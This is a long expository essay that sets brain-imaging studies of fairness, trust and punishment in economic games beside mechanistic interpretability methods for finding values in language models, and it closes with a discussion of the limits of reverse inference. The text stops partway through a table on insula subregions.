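# Lessons from brain imaging of fairness for locating values inside neural networks

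## Fairness games, brain scans and the parts of a language model

Neuroeconomics is the study of economic choices by measuring the brain. Researchers scan people while they bargain over small sums of money, and look for brain regions whose activity correlates with fairness, generosity or trust. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, similarly try to work out which internal parts of a trained artificial neural network produce which behaviour. Some of them have recently used the same bargaining games, with a large language model (a network trained to predict text) in place of the human player.

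Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, linked unfair offers to the anterior insula, a region of folded cortex deep in the side of the brain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, identified internal features that contribute to a model's generous choices. These findings can be shortened to the claims that the insula registers unfairness and that certain features carry a model's altruism. Both claims locate a value inside a system. A value here is a person's or model's disposition to weigh some consideration, such as an equal split, in choices across many settings. Whether either claim is true depends on what the games and the instruments measure, and most of all on what it means for a part to "register" or "carry" something.

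### Three games about money

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is $10, the players meet only once, and each cares only about their own money. The responder would then accept $1 because it is better than nothing. The proposer can foresee this and so offers the smallest amount possible.

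In practice, the most common offer in industrialised cultures is around half, whatever the sum, according to Sanfey and colleagues. Responders reject offers of about 20 percent roughly half the time. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to make the proposer lose $8.

In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give, and the recipient cannot reject the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, call the game a pure measure of prosociality for that reason. A purely self-interested dictator would give nothing. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which Zhang and colleagues use as their human benchmark, dictators gave about 28 percent on average. Giving varied widely, and more than a third of dictators gave nothing. Proposers in the ultimatum game offer more, about 40 percent on average, so part of their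 apparent fairness is probably fear of rejection.

In the trust game, an investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. In the original version, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995, each player started with $10 and the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. A self-interested trustee keeps everything, so a self-interested investor who expects this sends nothing. Yet Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) recounts that 30 of the 32 investors sent money, $5.16 on average. Investors in that study lost money on average, and *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006) reports that many later experiments found the same.

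The trust game is now a standard research tool. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the procedure affects how people play. For example, investors send different amounts when the counterpart is simulated. This complicates brain imaging studies, where experimenters often script the other player's moves.

Despite its name, the trust game may also not measure trust. An investor may send money because they expect to get some back, or simply as a gift. Researchers have tried to separate the two motives by comparing the trust game with a dictator game of the same structure. Ashraf and colleagues describe two such comparisons, in which expected trustworthiness explained only a fairly small part of the money sent. So a brain region that is more active when people send money might be associated with trust, generosity or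 taking a gamble.

Economists often turn behaviour of this kind into a number. In a simple model that Niszczota and Antoniou set out, a player who gives less than a social norm pays a psychological cost:

u = x − γ(n − c)²

Here x is the money the player keeps, c is the amount given, n is the norm, and γ is how much the player minds falling short of it. Giving the norm or more carries no penalty. A dictator with $10 and a norm of $5 keeps 10 − c, and u is largest at c = 5 − 1/(2γ), as long as that is above zero. With γ at 0.25, the dictator gives $3. With γ at 0.1 or below, the dictator gives nothing, and as γ grows, the gift approaches an even split. A gift of $2.80 corresponds to a γ of about 0.23.

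The parameter γ is a reasonable stand-in for a value in the sense above, at least within one game. But γ summarizes choices, and the formula doesn't require any part of the brain or of a network to hold that number. Several processes could together produce the same gifts with no single part responsible, so whether such a part exists is an empirical question.

### What a brain scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons itself. When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen, and within a few seconds nearby vessels widen and bring in more fresh blood than the tissue needs. Haemoglobin slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field when it has given up its oxygen but hardly does so while still carrying it, so the inflow raises the signal. The signal peaks about five seconds after the event that triggered it and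 takes longer still to fade.

The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, usually a few millimetres on a side, and produces one number for each voxel every second or two. Each voxel holds several hundred thousand neurons or more. If two groups of neurons with different functions sit in the same voxel, the scanner combines their activity into a single number.

That number means little by itself, so researchers compare conditions. For each voxel, they estimate the average response to, say, unfair offers and to fair offers, subtract one from the other, and divide the difference by its uncertainty. This is called a contrast, and the coloured blobs in published brain images mark the voxels where it is large. The subtraction should cancel out whatever the two conditions share, such as reading a screen or pressing a button, but it keeps everything that differs between them. An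 unfair offer is also less money and a harder decision than a fair one, so researchers need further control conditions to separate these effects from that of unfairness.

Researchers also need a rule for what counts as a large difference. Sanfey and colleagues coloured the voxels that passed P < 0.001, a threshold that a voxel with no real difference would pass about once in a thousand tests. That is strict for a single test, but a scan of the whole brain may contain 50,000 voxels, each with its own test, so about 50 would pass by chance alone. Researchers usually address this by setting a stricter threshold or requiring many neighbouring voxels to pass together.

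A contrast that survives all this supports the claim that the insula is more active when an offer is unfair. It does not follow that a person whose insula is active is responding to unfairness.

### What is inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Zhang and colleagues examined, has 32 layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, so in a dictator game it assigns one probability to "50", another to "20", and so on.

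Each layer adds to the running vector and does not replace it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the update in two steps:

- x′ = x + attention(x)
- x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Because the steps are additions, researchers can split the vector at any layer into contributions from earlier parts.

The attention step consists of many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. One set of a head's weights determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one, and another determines what to copy from them. In the sentence "Anna has $100 and may give some to Ben", a head might bring information about the $100 to the position where the model must produce an amount. The feed-forward step works on each position separately and consists of neurons. One set of a neuron's weights determines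 which pattern activates it, and another determines what it adds to the running vector.

A researcher with the model's weights can record every activation exactly and repeat the run as often as needed, which no neuroscientist can do with a person. But the recordings don't come with an explanation of what the activations mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and single attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little.

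Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers a, typically 16 to 128 times as long, and then rebuilds x from that list. Training minimises the sum of two things:

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries in a)

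The second term pushes most entries to zero, so only a few are active on any one input. Each entry corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a sparse autoencoder feature. Zhang and colleagues searched a set of more than eight million features across the layers of Llama. A brain scan has tens of thousands of voxels, so the problem of many tests recurs here on a larger scale.

A person or another language model labels each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, or by checking which output words it makes more likely. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this procedure can give plausible labels even to arbitrarily chosen directions, and that a label is a hypothesis until someone tests it. Autoencoders also reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of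 an autoencoder with 16 million features. The output lacked information that GPT-4 had been using, and its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To probe for fairness, they would collect descriptions of fair and unfair splits, record the activations at some layer, and test whether the classifier can sort new cases. Success shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it, and a flexible enough probe may learn to solve the task itself from the activations.

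To ablate a component, researchers set its activation to zero or to its average and measure how the output changes. Ablation is the closest interpretability method to a brain lesion, though it is much more precise and fully reversible. Zeroing a component may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and any odd behaviour may result from that state rather than from the loss of the component's function.

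Activation patching avoids some of this by using activations the model has actually produced. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". Researchers record a component's activation on the Italian prompt and insert it during a run on the French one. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component matters for the difference between the prompts. This comparison doesn't reveal the components that determine that the answer should be a city, because both prompts call for one. An fMRI contrast has the same limitation, because it also shows only what differs between the chosen conditions.

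Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

x_new = x + αv

The steering vector v is often the average activation on prompts that bring out a behaviour minus the average on prompts that bring out its opposite, and α sets the steering strength. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* cautions that if v overlaps with the directions of other concepts, steering with it will also affect those concepts.

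### Readable, used, specific, exclusive

The claim that a part of a brain or language model carries a value can mean four different things. Researchers in both fields often have evidence for one of them but use wording that suggests another.

The weakest claim is that the value is *readable* from the place, meaning that an observer who sees only the activity there can tell, better than chance and on new cases, whether the consideration is in play. Contrasts and probes provide evidence about this. A place can be readable without affecting behavior, just as a fuel gauge shows how much is in the tank but doesn't change how far the car can go.

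A stronger claim is that the place is *used* in the choice, so that a change there changes what the person or model does. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, so this claim needs an intervention. Steering shows that a strong enough push along some direction can alter a choice. To argue that the choice ordinarily depends on that place, researchers need ablation or patching at activation levels the model reaches by itself.

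The place may be used without being *specific* to the value. Suppose a model needs some component to write any number. Ablating it would disrupt the model's giving in the dictator game, but also its arithmetic, so it would be wrong to call it an altruism component. To show specificity, researchers have to show that when the value is absent, the place is mostly inactive or interfering with it has little effect. This test is hard to pass for the insula, which is also active in pain, hunger and thirst, and for neurons and attention heads that respond to several things.

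The last claim is that the place is *exclusive*, meaning that the value is located there and nowhere else. Everyday phrases like "the fairness region" or "the honesty neuron" imply this claim, which is the hardest of the four to establish. Representations in language models can be spread over several heads or layers. In some networks, other components also take over a job when researchers ablate the one that normally does it. Ablation therefore doesn't prove that a component was uninvolved when the choice stays the same, or that it acted alone when the choice changes. Neither of the two original papers makes this claim. Sanfey and colleagues found more activity in two other regions in the same comparison, and Zhang and colleagues write that their features may capture only part of what produces a generous choice.

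## Brain imaging studies of fairness and trust

Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people as they played the responder in the ultimatum game. Before the scan, each participant met ten partners and learned that they would play one game with each. The experimenters added that no partner would find out how the participant had treated the others, so rejecting a low offer could not lead to better offers later.

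Each participant played 30 rounds in random order. In ten, the screen showed a partner's photograph and name, followed by that partner's offer for splitting $10. In another ten, a computer made the same offers. The remaining ten were control rounds, in which participants received money just for pressing a button. The experimenters, not the partners, had set the "human" offers in advance: five even splits, one of $7 to $3, two of $8 to $2 and two of $9 to $1. Every participant therefore saw the same range of offers, but only five unfair ones from a person.

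Participants accepted all the even splits. They rejected offers of $1 and $2 more often when a person seemed to be making them than when a computer did. Activity in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain was higher for unfair human offers than for fair ones. The same was true in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), a frontal region often linked to control and to keeping a goal in mind, and in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

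The computer and control rounds helped separate the unfairness of an offer from its small size. The insula was more active for unfair offers from people than for the same offers from a computer or for small sums in the control rounds. Low payment alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, but something other than unfairness still might, such as surprise or wondering what the other player is like.

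The researchers then tested whether insula activity was related to the decision. Participants whose right insula was more active during unfair offers accepted fewer of them (r = −0.45), a correlation that accounts for about a fifth of the variation in acceptance rates. Among unfair offers, the right insula was also more active for those that participants later rejected (P = 0.028). Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only effects in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the second P value to 0.056, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

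DLPFC activity had almost no relation to acceptance (r = 0.04). Sanfey and colleagues therefore compared activity in the insula and the DLPFC, and found that the insula was more active than the DLPFC before rejections and less active before acceptances. They caution that the strength of the fMRI signal is hard to compare across regions.

They interpret the insula as representing an emotional goal of resisting unfairness, the DLPFC as representing a cognitive goal of accumulating money, and the anterior cingulate as reflecting the conflict between them. They linked the insula to emotion because earlier experiments had found activity in the same part of it during anger and disgust, an inference that critics later attacked. The evidence for the DLPFC's role is weaker. The DLPFC was less active for fair offers, even though accepting them also earns money, so the interpretation must further assume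 that unfair offers take more effort to accept. Later brain stimulation experiments also cast doubt on this interpretation of the DLPFC.

### Punishment, trust and the caudate

A year later, de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, studied how people treat someone who has cheated them. They used positron emission tomography, which maps where the blood carries an injected, weakly radioactive tracer.

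In their version of the trust game, both players start with 10 units. If the investor sends all 10, the experimenter quadruples them, which leaves the trustee with 50 and the investor with nothing. The trustee then returns half or nothing. After a betrayal, the investor had one minute to decide whether to assign up to 20 punishment points, and the researchers scanned that minute. Fifteen men took part as investors, and the analysis covers the 14 who sent their money. Each of them met four betrayals, under different rules:

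| Condition | Who decided to keep the money | Cost per point to the investor | Cost per point to the trustee | Investors who reduced the trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | The trustee | 1 | 2 | 12 of 14 |
| Free | The trustee | 0 | 2 | 14 of 14 |
| Symbolic | The trustee | 0 | 0 | Not possible |
| Random | A random device | 1 | 2 | 3 of 14 |

The caudate nucleus was more active in the costly and free conditions than in the symbolic and random ones. This difference appeared in all five comparisons where the researchers had predicted it. The caudate is part of the striatum, a group of structures deep in the brain that earlier experiments had found active when people and animals receive rewards.

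Men with more caudate activity spent more on punishment in the costly condition. Perhaps punishing harder produced more satisfaction, or men who expected more satisfaction punished harder. To distinguish these explanations, de Quervain and colleagues compared the 11 men who had imposed the maximum punishment when it was free. These men had all punished equally, so severity couldn't explain differences in their caudate activity. Those with more activity in the free condition spent more in the costly one. The researchers concluded that caudate activity reflects the anticipated satisfaction of punishing a cheat.

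The comparison of the 11 men is clever, and it suggests that the activity is related to how much someone wants to punish. It is less clear whether wanting to punish involves satisfaction. In the costly and free conditions, nearly everyone was about to do something that had an effect. In the symbolic condition nobody could, and in the random condition few chose to. The contrast between these conditions would look much the same if the caudate were active whenever people prepare an effective action that they are motivated to take, whether or not the action is pleasant. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, a review that covers this experiment, also says that striatal activity doesn't imply pleasure as such, and ties it more generally to the reinforcement of some behaviours over others.

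The caudate came up again when King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005), in *Getting to Know You*, scanned investor and trustee at the same time. Their 48 pairs played ten rounds with the same partner, and both players made real decisions. In each round the investor could send up to 20 units, which the experimenters tripled. To measure how kindly the investor answered the trustee's last move, the researchers defined

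reciprocity in round j = ΔI_j − ΔR_(j−1)

where ΔI is the change in the share of the 20 units that the investor sent, and ΔR is the preceding change in the share that the trustee returned. If the trustee cuts the repayment by 10 percentage points and the investor nevertheless sends 10 points more, reciprocity is 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2. The researchers called values above 0.05 benevolent and values below −0.025 malevolent.

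The head of the trustee's caudate was more active after a benevolent investment appeared on the screen than after a malevolent or neutral one. No other region showed a difference between benevolent and malevolent investments. The same voxels were also more active before the trustee increased repayment than before the trustee decreased it. King-Casas and colleagues named this difference the "intention to trust". It peaked about ten seconds after the investment appeared in rounds 3 and 4, but about four seconds before it appeared by rounds 7 and 8. They took this 14-second shift as a sign that the trustee was building a model of the investor. In a separate experiment without scanning, 21 other trustees guessed the coming investment, and their guesses became more accurate over the same rounds.

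The timing result is good evidence that trustees learn to anticipate something, but they might be anticipating the money that a generous investment brings. King-Casas and colleagues compare the shift to conditioning experiments in which a light regularly precedes a squirt of juice. Dopamine neurons fire at the juice at first, and after repeated pairings they fire at the light. A trustee who comes to expect more money might show the same shift without intending anything. The investor's reciprocity also predicted the trustee's next repayment (r = 0.56), so any signal that tracks the investor's generosity will tend to precede a higher repayment. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a later review, describes the caudate activity as a possible signal of expected reciprocity, and warns against assuming that the decisions to trust and to repay trust have the same neural basis.

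### Fairness as a reward

Fehr, who co-wrote the punishment study, and Camerer, who co-wrote the repeated trust study, argued in *Social neuroeconomics* (2007) for a shared hedonic interpretation of such findings, in which people act fairly, generously or trustingly partly because they find it rewarding. Activity in the striatum during these behaviours was a main part of their evidence.

Tabibnia, Satpute and Lieberman (2008), in *The Sunny Side of Fairness*, looked for a reward response to fairness itself. To separate fairness from the size of the offer, they kept the offer the same and varied the total being split. A responder might be offered $5 out of $10 in one round and $5 out of $23 in another. According to UCLA Health's *Brain reacts to fairness as it does to money and chocolate*, the participants were 12 students, nine of them women.

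Participants reported being happier with fair offers than with unfair ones of equal value. Several regions associated with reward were also more active during fair offers, including the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. People who tended to accept unfair offers had more activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which other studies link to regulating emotion, and less in the anterior insula. Tabibnia told UCLA Health that this is what happens in the brain "when people swallow their pride".

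Holding the offer at $5 removes the most obvious confound, but the fair and unfair offers still differed in how much money responders could expect to receive. Participants turned down about half of the offers worth 20 to 30 percent of the total, so responders offered $5 out of $23 knew they would often end up with nothing. Most of the reward regions stayed inactive even when participants accepted unfair offers, which partly answers this objection. The happiness ratings, which measure feeling separately from the scan, also support the claim that people enjoy fair offers, but more evidence is needed to show that activity in the ventral striatum is that enjoyment.

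Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2010) studied responses to unearned payments in 40 male volunteers. The researchers paired the men and gave one member of each pair, chosen at random, $50. The volunteers then considered a series of possible payments to themselves and to the other person, such as $50 for one and $20 for the other. According to Caltech, where much of the work took place, reward regions in men who had started with nothing were more active for their own payments and showed essentially no response to payments to the other person. In men who had started with $50, these regions responded more strongly to payments to the other person than to their own.

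The responses seem to reflect some sensitivity to who has how much. Another $50 may matter less to someone who already has $50, which would explain the richer volunteers' weaker response to their own payments, but not why only they responded to payments to the other person. The researchers describe this sensitivity differently. John O'Doherty said that the basic processing of rewards reflects a dislike of inequality and not just a social rule, while Colin Camerer suggested that the payment to the poorer person relieves the richer one's guilt. The scans are compatible with both motives. A commentary in Discover expressed some doubt that the results show a liking for equality. The volunteers also only evaluated the payments, so the experiment shows a signal that is readable in the sense of the previous section, but not whether anyone would act on it. O'Doherty named the link to behaviour as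 the next thing to study.

### Meals for orphans

In all these experiments, participants had something to gain or lose, or a partner to compare themselves with. *The Right and the Good* (Hsu, Anen and Quartz, 2008) removed both. Its 26 participants made decisions about children in a Ugandan orphanage, to which the experimenters donated real money. Each child in a group of three started with enough money for 24 meals. In each of 18 trials, the participant decided whether one child would lose meals or the two others would. Spreading the loss over two children usually took away more meals in total, so participants often had to trade equity against efficiency.

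Hsu and colleagues described the choices with a simple model:

ΔU = ΔM − αΔG

ΔM is how many more meals the chosen option saves than the other option. G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, which here is 0 when all three children lose equally. ΔG is how much more unequal the chosen option is, and α is how much the participant minds inequality. Across the group, α was 6.95.

Suppose the options are to take 23 meals from one child, or 21 and 5 from two others. The first option saves three meals but makes the Gini coefficient 0.128 higher, so ΔU = 3 − 6.95 × 0.128, or about 2.1 in its favour. If the second option instead takes 13 meals from each of the two children, the difference in the Gini coefficient grows to 0.333 and ΔU falls to about 0.7. The share of participants who took the meals from the single child also fell, from 62 percent to 54 percent.

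In the 24 usable scans, insula activity at the moment of choice varied with ΔG but not with ΔM. It was higher the fairer the chosen option was compared with the rejected one. Activity in the putamen, another part of the striatum, varied with the number of meals, and activity in a small region around the caudate varied with ΔU. The anatomy is less clear-cut than these results suggest. Of the 42 voxels in the ΔU region, 24 were in the caudate and 13 in a neighbouring area, and the researchers doubted that fMRI could settle which of the two mattered. The insula activity was also further back than in the ultimatum game studies.

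The direction of the insula result is also puzzling, because Sanfey and colleagues found more insula activity for unfair offers, whereas here it accompanied fair choices. Hsu and colleagues respond that rejecting an ultimatum offer leaves both players with nothing, which is an equal split. On this view, high insula activity precedes the more equal outcome in both experiments. This explanation depends on the link between insula activity and rejection, which was the weaker part of the 2003 result.

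"The Right and the Good" (Hsu, Anen and Quartz, 2008) describes negative emotion in the insula as "biasing" people towards fairness, but adds that fMRI can't establish this causal claim. Quartz was less cautious in a Caltech press release, saying that the emotional response to unfairness drives people to be fair and that the impulse isn't a complicated thing that people learn. The participants were between 29 and 55 years old, so the experiment can't show whether they had learned this impulse.

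### Which activations recur

The difference in brain activity between unfair and fair offers in the ultimatum game has held up best. A first pooled analysis in 2014 covered 11 fMRI studies with 282 participants, and *Neural signatures of fairness-related normative decision making in the ultimatum game* (Feng and colleagues, 2015) reported another. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* summarizes the meta-analyses and lists the insula, the amygdala, the anterior cingulate and several prefrontal areas among the regions involved when people receive unfair offers. That list covers all three regions that Sanfey and colleagues reported.

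Single studies with larger samples agree. *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game*, with 68 participants and a whole-brain corrected threshold, reports more activity for unfair offers in the insula, the anterior cingulate and the middle frontal gyrus, which includes much of the DLPFC. In *Mindfulness training increases cooperative decision making in economic exchanges*, which scanned 50 responders, activity in the anterior insula rose steadily with the unfairness of the offer. The effect was weaker in *Neural correlates of decision making after unfair treatment*, which found only 20 voxels in the right anterior insula, at an uncorrected threshold.

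The relation between the insula and rejection is much less consistent. Tabibnia and colleagues found it in the same direction as Sanfey and colleagues. But in *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game*, the insula was more active when participants made the less usual choice, either accepting an unfair offer or rejecting a fair one. Tomasino, Lotto and colleagues (2013), in *Framing the ultimatum game*, found that the difference in insular activity between accepting and rejecting depended on whether the proposer described the same split as "I give you" or "I take". They also cite an experiment by Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which anterior insula activity accompanied rejections that responders made on behalf of somebody else, who would bear the cost. This fits a response to broken norms at least as well as a response to personal insult, because the responders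 were not the victims of the unfair split.

People who break the norm themselves show similar activity. In *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions* (Güroğlu, Will and Crone, 2014), participants chose between an equal and an unequal split. Choosing the unequal one was associated with activity in the anterior insula, the DLPFC and the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate, whether the participant or the other person got more. Participants who gave the other person more were being generous, so the activity these regions show in both games can't reflect only the experience of unfair treatment.

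The evidence on the striatum is more mixed. The testosterone study found more caudate activity for unfair offers than for fair ones, the reverse of what a simple link between fairness and reward would predict. *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism during the acceptance of unfair offers* reports four areas that were more active for fair offers, none of them in the striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Tabibnia and colleagues' result may therefore depend on comparing offers of equal value. The caudate is also active in trust games, but its activity has a different meaning there. *The Caudate Signals Bad Reputation during Trust Decisions* reports scans of 31 people playing as investors and, according to its title, links the caudate to partners with a bad record. King-Casas and colleagues had instead found it more active in trustees after a kind investment.

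Pooled imaging evidence on trust is also harder to interpret, because investors and trustees face different decisions. Bellucci, Feng and colleagues, in *The role of the anterior insula in social norm compliance and enforcement*, combined trust and ultimatum games in one meta-analysis to ask whether the upper and lower parts of the anterior insula serve different processes. Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues (2021), in *A meta‐analysis on shared and distinct neural correlates of the decision‐making*, pooled 24 studies of punishment that upholds a norm and 19 of retaliation. The insula on both sides of the brain was again among the reliably active regions. The behavioural evidence is much more extensive. Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues (2025), in *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, drew on 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

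### What pooled peaks can show

Most imaging papers publish a table of peaks, the coordinates where a contrast was strongest, instead of their full brain maps. A coordinate-based meta-analysis starts from these tables, so it loses much of the information in the scans. One meta-analysis of social punishment reduced the scans of 383 people to 191 peaks.

In the most common method, activation likelihood estimation, the analyst replaces each peak with a small blurred sphere, since the true location is uncertain. The blur is narrower for larger samples. Every study then gives each voxel a probability p that an activation lies there, and the analyst combines the studies:

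ALE = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

If three studies each give a voxel a probability of 0.1, its score is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. The analyst compares the scores with those from peaks scattered at random over the brain, and keeps the regions where real peaks cluster more than expected by chance. A region that passes has shown up in roughly the same place in several experiments, often from different laboratories and scanners. This is evidence that the 2003 insula result was not a fluke of its 19-person sample.

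However, the score measures how well studies agree on location, not the size of an effect. A region that responds weakly in every study can score higher than one that responds strongly in a few. Studies that found nothing in the insula contribute no peak there, and unpublished studies contribute nothing. The analysis can mix peaks from lenient and strict thresholds, and researchers who search only the insula can report peaks only there. The 2014 analysis avoided some of these problems by estimating effect sizes and using full statistical maps as well as peaks.

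Pooling experiments can't remove a confound they all share. If unfair offers are usually smaller, rarer and harder to decide about, 11 studies could agree because they all measured the response to small, rare and difficult offers, rather than to unfairness. We also can't learn what else produces activity in a region from studies agreeing that activity occurs there during unfair offers. Bartra, McGuire and Kable pooled 206 fMRI studies of how people value the options in front of them, most of which had nothing to do with fairness. In several regions, including the anterior insula, activity rose with an option's value in some studies and fell with it in others, both more often than chance would predict.

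## Inferring a mental process from an active brain region

The pooled studies support a forward inference, from a known event to the brain activity that accompanies it. When people receive unfair offers, their anterior insula becomes more active on average. The best-known interpretations rely on reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process. Sanfey and colleagues inferred an emotional reaction from activity in the insula, and de Quervain and colleagues inferred satisfaction from activity in the caudate. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack worked out how much reverse inference can show.

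Poldrack breaks the reasoning into three steps:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably engaged in mental process X.
3. So people doing task A were engaged in process X.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Rain comes with clouds, but a cloudy sky doesn't prove that it is raining. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid only if area Z were active in process X and no other, making it perfectly specific in the sense of the first section.

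Poldrack writes that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, uses such reasoning to explain activity that the researchers did not expect. In some papers, the main result depends on it. His two examples are the punishment experiment by de Quervain and colleagues and a scan of rats whose striatum was more active while pups suckled than after a dose of cocaine. The researchers who scanned the rats concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

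### Clouds, rain and Broca's area

An invalid argument can still provide evidence. In an example of Poldrack's, it rains on 20 percent of days, the sky is cloudy on 30 percent, and it never rains without clouds. Someone who sees clouds should raise the probability of rain from 20 to 67 percent. Clouds are informative because few dry days are cloudy.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. With odds defined as p/(1 − p),

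odds of X after seeing the activity = odds of X before × P(active | X) / P(active | not X)

The last ratio is the Bayes factor. For the clouds it is 1/0.125, or 8. A region that is active in almost every task has a Bayes factor near 1 for almost any process, however reliably that process activates it. Likewise, the label "altruism" on a language model's feature is informative only if the feature is rarely active on unrelated text.

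To see how large Bayes factors are in practice, Poldrack turned to BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He tested a familiar claim, that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, shows that someone is processing language. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in this area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it:

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
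|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 0.191/0.085, or about 2.3. A researcher who thought it equally likely that a task did or did not involve language should raise the probability that it did from 0.5 to 0.69 after seeing the activity. By a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. The table also shows that most of the database's comparisons with activity in the cube did not involve language.

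The starting probability, or prior, matters as much as the Bayes factor. Researchers mostly reach for reverse inference when the task did not directly manipulate the process in question, so the prior is often low. Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of other sizes, and the Bayes factors he obtained lead to the following probabilities:

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Probability of language, from a prior of 0.5 | From a prior of 0.1 |
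|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Smaller regions were more selective, but researchers rarely reason about regions that small. In one standard atlas, the part of the frontal lobe that people often equate with Broca's area has the volume of a 28 mm cube. "Language" is also a very broad category. Inferences about fairness usually concern something narrower, such as disgust at unfair treatment, and BrainMap's categories were too coarse to test such inferences.

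### How often the insula is active

In a 2011 New York Times article, Martin Lindstrom described an experiment in which 16 young adults saw and heard ringing iPhones. Their insula became active, and because other studies had linked the insula to love and compassion, he concluded that they loved their phones. Tal Yarkoni replied in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging* that language, working memory, pain, anger and much else also activate the insula, and that almost any picture or sound would probably do so. A simpler explanation is that people pay attention to a ringing phone.

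Yarkoni quotes Poldrack's estimate that the anterior insula is active in nearly a third of all imaging studies. Poldrack gives a lower figure in lecture slides, up to 20 percent for some voxels. Both cite a 2011 analysis that Yarkoni led, and the figures may differ because a whole region is active more often than any single voxel in it. By either figure, the insula is one of the most frequently active regions. *NeuroVault.org*, which describes a public archive of full brain maps, reports that the frontal part of the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate are also among the most frequently active regions in that archive, so the pattern isn't caused by how papers list their peaks.

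These figures limit how large the Bayes factor can be. If disgust always activated the insula, and few studies in the literature involved disgust, P(active | disgust) would be 1 and P(active | no disgust) would be close to the overall activation rate. The Bayes factor could then not go much above 5 with an overall rate of 20 percent, or much above 3 with a rate of one third. So without information about the task, insula activity is at most moderate evidence for disgust.

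Some parts of the insula may be more selective than others. In *Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition*, Chang, Yarkoni, Sanfey and colleagues (2012) scanned 17 people at rest and grouped voxels in the insula whose activity rose and fell with the same other parts of the brain. This divided the insula into a lower front part, an upper front part and a back part. They then used Neurosynth, a database of coordinates and words automatically extracted from published papers, to find the network of regions that tended to be active together with each part across nearly 4,400 studies.

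For each of 200 topics, they compared these networks with two maps of the brain. A forward map shows where studies of the topic tend to find activity. A reverse map shows where activity makes it more likely that a study is about the topic. The correlations for three of the topics were:

| Topic | Map | Lower front | Upper front | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Forward | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
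| Emotion | Reverse | 0.49 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| Task switching | Forward | −0.08 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Task switching | Reverse | −0.18 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Pain | Forward | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Pain | Reverse | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

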